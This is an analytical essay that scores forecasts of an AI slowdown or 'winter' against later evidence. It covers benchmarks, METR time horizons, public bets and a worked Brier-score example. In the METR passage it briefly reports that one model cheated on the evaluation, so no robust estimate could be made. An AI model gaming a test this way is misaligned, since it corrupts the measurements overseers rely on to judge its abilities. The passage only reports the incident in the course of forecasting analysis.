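The AI researcher Filip Piekniewski was bolder. *AI winter is well on its way* (Piekniewski, 2018) used the heading "Deep learning (does not) scale" and forecast an AI winter, a collapse in interest and funding, "perhaps sooner rather than later". He based this partly on image-recognition networks, which had levelled off at about 100 times the computation of AlexNet, the network that set off the boom in 2012. He doubted that an AlexNet 1,000 times bigger would be qualitatively better. He compared a winter to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come but impossible to date. Nine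 days later, *AI winter addendum* added that a winter becomes official only long after early-stage funding has dried up, so scorers can at least measure that funding. He wanted to replace current methods with networks that predict everything they perceive, an idea close to LeCun's, so he wasn't forecasting a need for symbols.

Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's vice president of AI, told Wired in December 2019 that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold a year. It had reached seven figures, he said, but would never reach nine or ten because "nobody can afford that". He concluded that "at some point we're going to hit the wall", and that in many ways the field already had. Ford, a writer on automation, quotes him at length in *Rule of the Robots* (2021). But Pesenti also said that "not every area has reached the limit of scaling", in a passage reposted by The Lowdown (2019), and that "the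 field is still progressing fast", according to Fudzilla's *AI about to hit a wall* (2019).

Martin Ford agreed in 2021 that scaling, the "primary engine of progress", was "beginning to sputter out". He expected any AI winter to be mild, because AI was already part of the business of the largest technology companies. He also thought a slowdown in scaling would push researchers towards new ideas, as slower gains in chip speed had pushed hardware designers.

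By early 2023, William Eden was forecasting another AI winter. Grunewald (2023) summarises his reasons in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*: AI was too unreliable and inscrutable, hardware limits would stop it from getting much better, or it wouldn't make enough money. Grunewald disagreed and put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%, defining a winter as a fall of at least half in annual global AI investment. His is the only one of these forecasts with a threshold, a date and a probability.

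### What their rivals predicted

Hinton made his best-known forecast in October 2020, when he told MIT Technology Review, "I do believe deep learning is going to be able to do everything." He added that this would take "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs", and gave the transformer as an example of an earlier one. Eponymous Pickle's *Deep Learning will do Everything* (2020) quotes a further condition from the interview, "a massive increase in scale". Marcus quoted only the first part in Nautilus, which makes Hinton sound as if he thought existing methods were enough. The full answer is more reasonable but also harder to test, since it has no deadline and doesn't say what would count as a breakthrough. If somebody built a symbolic module into a network and it worked, Hinton's supporters could call that a conceptual breakthrough in deep learning.

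Hinton had been more precise in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" deep learning would do better than them within five years. Marcus pointed out in 2022 that not one radiologist had been replaced. Carmakers also gave dates for self-driving cars. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) reports that Elon Musk forecast them by 2018, General Motors by 2019 and Ford by 2021. Piekniewski was right to distrust such promises.

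Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more accurate forecast. According to the Nautilus essay, he claimed that computers that could think, read legal documents and give medical advice were only a few years away. Marcus compared this to the hype around IBM's Watson. Chatbots now read legal documents and give medical advice every day, though not always reliably, but no benchmark can establish whether they think.

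Musk's forecasts of AGI drew two offers of a bet. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, offered the first in response to a tweet. In 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus disagreed in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus was right. In 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still described himself as only "70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

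*AI 2027*, a scenario that five researchers published in early 2025, said AI could plausibly outperform humans on a meaningful range of cognitive tasks by 2027. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the researchers reviewed their work in February 2026, estimated that progress had run at about two-thirds of the expected pace, and moved their forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Few forecasters in this dispute have published a numerical check of their own forecasts.

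### Whether whole systems have stalled

The first claim is the easiest to check. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Its top score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 142 for o1 in December 2024 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is a gain of about 16 points in the first 21 months and about 25 in the next 21, so progress on the index sped up instead of stalling. A point has no fixed meaning outside the index, so these gains don't show that practical progress became about 50% faster.

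METR's 50% time horizons rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. These estimates are rough. In March 2026, METR corrected an assumption that had inflated some recent values by up to 20%, a small error compared with a 200-fold rise. A bigger problem is that METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In May it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and a month later it had no robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR's data therefore rule out a stall up to early 2026, but they couldn't reveal a slowdown since then.

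Both measures favour work that software can grade, so they would not show a stall in work that is hard to check. But none of the sceptics quoted here limited their forecast to hard-to-check work.

### The world without aids

Ideally, researchers would test the second claim by training a series of networks that differ only in size, data and computation, and running them without tools or verifiers. The closest real example after the 2018 forecasts is GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020 mainly by enlarging GPT-2 from 1.5 billion weights to 175 billion. GPT-3 had no tools and no verifier in its training, and it could do far more than GPT-2. It was also almost 3,000 times the size of AlexNet. Piekniewski could reply that GPT-3 differed from AlexNet in architecture and worked on text, and he did say that researchers had to change architectures to make progress. But enlarging a network clearly still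 made it more capable after he and Marcus had expressed their doubts.

Later comparisons don't isolate the effect of model size, because newer models also had different data, longer reasoning and more training on verifiable rewards, and developers now rarely publish how large their models are. Without tools, newer models do better than older ones on Humanity's Last Exam and on olympiad mathematics, and they invent fewer sources when they can't search. But the lowest rate of invented software packages has hardly changed since 2024.

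The two sides still disagree about scale. Marcus says scaling laws are only observations, like Moore's law for computer chips, and that the trend has already begun to fade. Brockman says a better first stage of training makes "all the other steps much easier", because the model needs to make fewer mistakes when it learns by trial and error. If he's right, gains that seem to come from later training depend partly on the larger network. Brockman was promoting a new model at the time and gave no figures.

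Sceptics and their opponents disagree about whether scaling alone would have stalled, and the past can't settle it because nobody saw what would have happened without the aids. The aids affected the networks in at least three ways. Developers used checkers in training. Programmers used tool-equipped models to write the software behind the next models. In January 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, according to Observer. Customers also paid for products that included search and code execution, which helped to fund larger networks. Without aids, bare models might have improved more slowly because there was less money and fewer checked examples. They might also have improved faster than the sceptics assume, because developers would have put all their effort into the network.

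### The scores

This table scores each forecast on what its author wrote at the time, using the evidence available by autumn 2026.

| Forecast | What it claimed | Score and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2018 | Deep learning may be near a wall | Wrong about whole systems, and too early about larger networks, since GPT-3 gained a great deal from size |
| | AGI will need other techniques | Open, since there is no agreement that AGI exists |
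| Piekniewski, 2018 | Deep learning doesn't scale | Wrong, at least for language |
| | A winter is coming, perhaps soon | Wrong about "soon", and otherwise impossible to refute |
| Pesenti, 2019 | Costs can't keep rising tenfold a year, or reach nine figures | Right about the rate but wrong about the ceiling: Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost over $100 million to train |
| Ford, 2021 | Scaling is losing force, and new ideas will follow | Too early on the first part, but reasoning models fit the second |
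| Marcus in Nautilus, 2022 | Scaling may be near its limits on truthfulness and reasoning | Wrong on reasoning, where bare models have since improved enormously, and closer on truthfulness |
| | Progress will very likely need symbols | Depends on the task and on what counts as a hybrid |
| Eden, 2023 | A winter is coming, because AI won't improve or pay enough | Wrong so far, with no fall in investment of the size that Grunewald specified |
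| Hinton, 2020 | Deep learning will do everything, after breakthroughs and more scale | Open, and impossible to refute without a date |
| Altman, 2021 | Computers will soon read legal documents and give medical advice | Right, though they still make errors |
| Musk, 2024 | AI will be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI could plausibly surpass people on many tasks by 2027 | Behind schedule, by its authors' own estimate |

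In Pesenti's case, a tenfold rise every year would have taken the cost from seven figures in 2019 to nine in 2021. Costs rose somewhat more slowly than that, so he was right that the pace couldn't last. But he underestimated what companies would pay. By October 2025, Marcus was calling the money staked on AGI "literally a trillion dollar bet".

The third claim has held up best, but it isn't in the table because none of these forecasters put a date on it. Models still hallucinate and make mistakes when details change, though less often than before. Marcus deserves some credit for identifying these weaknesses early, and would deserve more if he had also forecast how much they would shrink.

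The sceptics' worst errors were about whether AI would keep improving, while their rivals' were mostly about dates. Vagueness protected both sides. Hinton's open-ended forecast and Piekniewski's "at some point" have not been disproved, but Hinton's five-year forecast and Piekniewski's "sooner rather than later" failed. People still make vague forecasts. In autumn 2026 Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, told the writer Robert Wright, "I think we're done with AI winters" (transcript in Shapira, *Is an AI Bubble Bursting*). Wright replied that investors had been nervous about AI for a couple of weeks.

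### Choosing the reading afterwards

Pesenti's interview was read in different ways from the start. Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* presented it as a warning about the whole field, while Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP* described AI as "useful and rapidly advancing". Pesenti's comments supported both headlines, so in 2026 a defender can quote the part about rapid progress and a critic can quote his remark about the wall.

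The measure of progress can change as well as the quotation. In a 2023 comment on *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, a reader argued that progress had already slowed, because GPT-4 came nearly three years after GPT-3, and GPT-3 only about a year after GPT-2. The dates are right, but the reader counted each new model number as an equal step, regardless of what the model could do.

Opponents can also attribute a forecast to someone who may not have made it. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander tells Pinker that he seems to have thought further gains implausible at each new GPT, starting in 2019. Alexander wrote this during a heated quarrel, so it's a poor basis for scoring Pinker. Pinker's own words might include conditions, as Hinton's did, that Alexander leaves out.

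In October 2018, Piekniewski wrote in *AI winter* that once the bubble burst, the people hyping AI would claim to have been "warning about AI winter all along". The bubble didn't burst, but sceptics could just as easily misrepresent their past forecasts after a boom.

A useful check is to ask what the forecaster would have said if events had gone the other way. Suppose AI had stalled in 2019. Marcus's readers would surely have taken the stall as confirmation of his wall, and he could hardly have objected. If they also take a boom driven by tools as confirmation, the forecast covers both outcomes and tells us very little. In terms of probability, an outcome should shift our opinion by the ratio

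P(outcome | the sceptics are right) / P(outcome | their rivals are right).

If the sceptics and their rivals would each have given a boom with tools a 60% chance, the ratio of their probabilities is 1 and the boom favours neither side. If the sceptics would have given it 60% and their rivals only 20%, the ratio is 3 and the boom supports the sceptics' view. But hardly anybody wrote down such numbers beforehand, so each side now supplies them from memory.

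### What the bets say about tools

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who expected dangerous AI within a few years. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven milestones and offered even odds that no more than one would occur by the start of 2026. The milestones included a robot that could reliably unload a dishwasher, a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, and a score above 90% on the MATH benchmark.

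The parties dealt with aids more carefully than most philosophers of AI have. The MATH milestone had a "no-calculator rule", which also banned programs that run code. The programming milestone counted only a model's first answer, so generating many and choosing the best was not allowed. One commenter objected that an AGI could sensibly call a calculator, so the unaided score had no obvious practical importance. The wider dispute is also about whether results achieved with aids should count, and here the parties had to settle that question before anyone knew the result.

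Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Neither waited for the milestones to be met, so their concessions show only that they had changed their minds. But the bet was partly about bare models, and both men, who had bet on slow progress, gave up with over two years to go. One of them wrote in a retrospective that anyone familiar with the benchmarks could have seen that the predictions were poor.

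The bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is still running. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, set out ten tasks on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Someone who took these odds purely to come out ahead would need to believe that AI had at least a

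20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%

chance of succeeding. The two men warn readers not to infer Marcus's own estimate from the odds, and both will donate whoever wins. In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage only a 17% chance.

Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, including following a new film and learning a new video game. Two need expert skill: writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and writing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Even if Brundage wins the six easier tasks, he still needs two of these four. The proof task looks the most likely, since many AI-written proofs now come with Lean versions,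 but the judges would want success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

The terms contain no general rule about tools. They allow at most roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, and they forbid ten completely separate systems. Some tasks imply their own rules. A system can't read reviews of the film or novel, and gluing together existing code libraries doesn't count as programming. But biographies must rest on reliable sources, which suggests that the system may search for them. For the video games, the judges may have to choose between harnesses. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows that this choice could greatly affect the result.

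Because the bet allows tools by default, it is a weak test of hybrids. If a language model with an interpreter and a proof checker completes eight tasks, Marcus will lose his $2,000 but could still claim that symbolic AI had won. He'll win the bet if AI completes only seven, even though systems will have improved enormously.

Other wagers handle aids in different ways:

- In 2025 Besiroglu, now betting on fast progress, wagered against the mathematician Daniel Litt that by March 2030 AI could write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*, says that the AI must work autonomously on at most $100,000 of computing per paper, with Litt as judge. The cap limits search without banning it, but much depends on whether failed attempts count towards it. Traders gave the AI a 63% chance in April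 2026.
- "Any amount of scaffolding is allowed" in Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community*, a question on a prediction market that uses play money. This is the reverse of the no-calculator rule.
- Marcus's predictions for 2029, as listed in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, say that "pure LLMs" (large language models) will still hallucinate, though other architectures may do better. A model with a search engine might or might not count as pure.

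Even careful forecasters leave gaps in their criteria. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check of one person's predictions, the author suspects that a good general harness could probably beat his strict criteria for an AI-made game. A commenter on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* doubts that a medal means much if the model has trained on earlier contest problems.

### One stall forecast, rewritten as two questions

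Marcus's 2022 sentence about scaling limits in reasoning can serve as an example. It needs a date, a test and a threshold, and it has to say what help the model gets. Suppose that a panel writes 200 new logic and planning puzzles in January 2029, after the models to be tested are fixed, so that none of them can have seen the puzzles in training. Each puzzle has a solution short enough to write out in 5,000 tokens, and comes in five wordings, some with irrelevant details. A model gets credit for a puzzle only if it solves all five versions. The two questions are then:

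1. **Bare model.** Will any language model released by 31 December 2028 solve at least 95% of the puzzles, with one attempt at each version and no tools, documents or outside checks?
2. **Whole system.** Will any system built on a language model released by 31 December 2028 solve at least 95% of the puzzles, using whatever search, code execution, verifiers and repeated attempts it likes, for up to $50 a puzzle?

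Nobody may help either system, and neither may see the answer key. The bare model can reason at any length before answering. The threshold is demanding, because a model with an independent 99% chance of solving each version would get all five right on only about 95% of puzzles.

Forecasters would give a probability for each question. The Brier score, a common way to grade them, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. Suppose a sceptic gives 20% for the bare model and 70% for the system, while a rival gives 80% and 90%. These are their average scores:

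| Result | Sceptic | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.265 | 0.725 |
| Only the system passes | 0.065 | 0.325 |
| Both pass | 0.365 | 0.025 |

If the panel had asked only whether "AI" would pass, and the system did, the sceptic would have scored 0.09 and the rival 0.01, which barely separates them. With two questions, the scores strongly favour the sceptic if only the system passes and the rival if both pass. Asking both also prevents either forecaster from claiming afterwards to have meant the other question.

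The two questions still don't test whether enlarging a network is enough, which was part of the original forecast. A bare model might pass because its developer had trained it against a symbolic checker or because it had a new architecture. Isolating the effect of scale would take a third question about two networks that differ only in scale, and only a developer willing to train both and publish the results could answer it.
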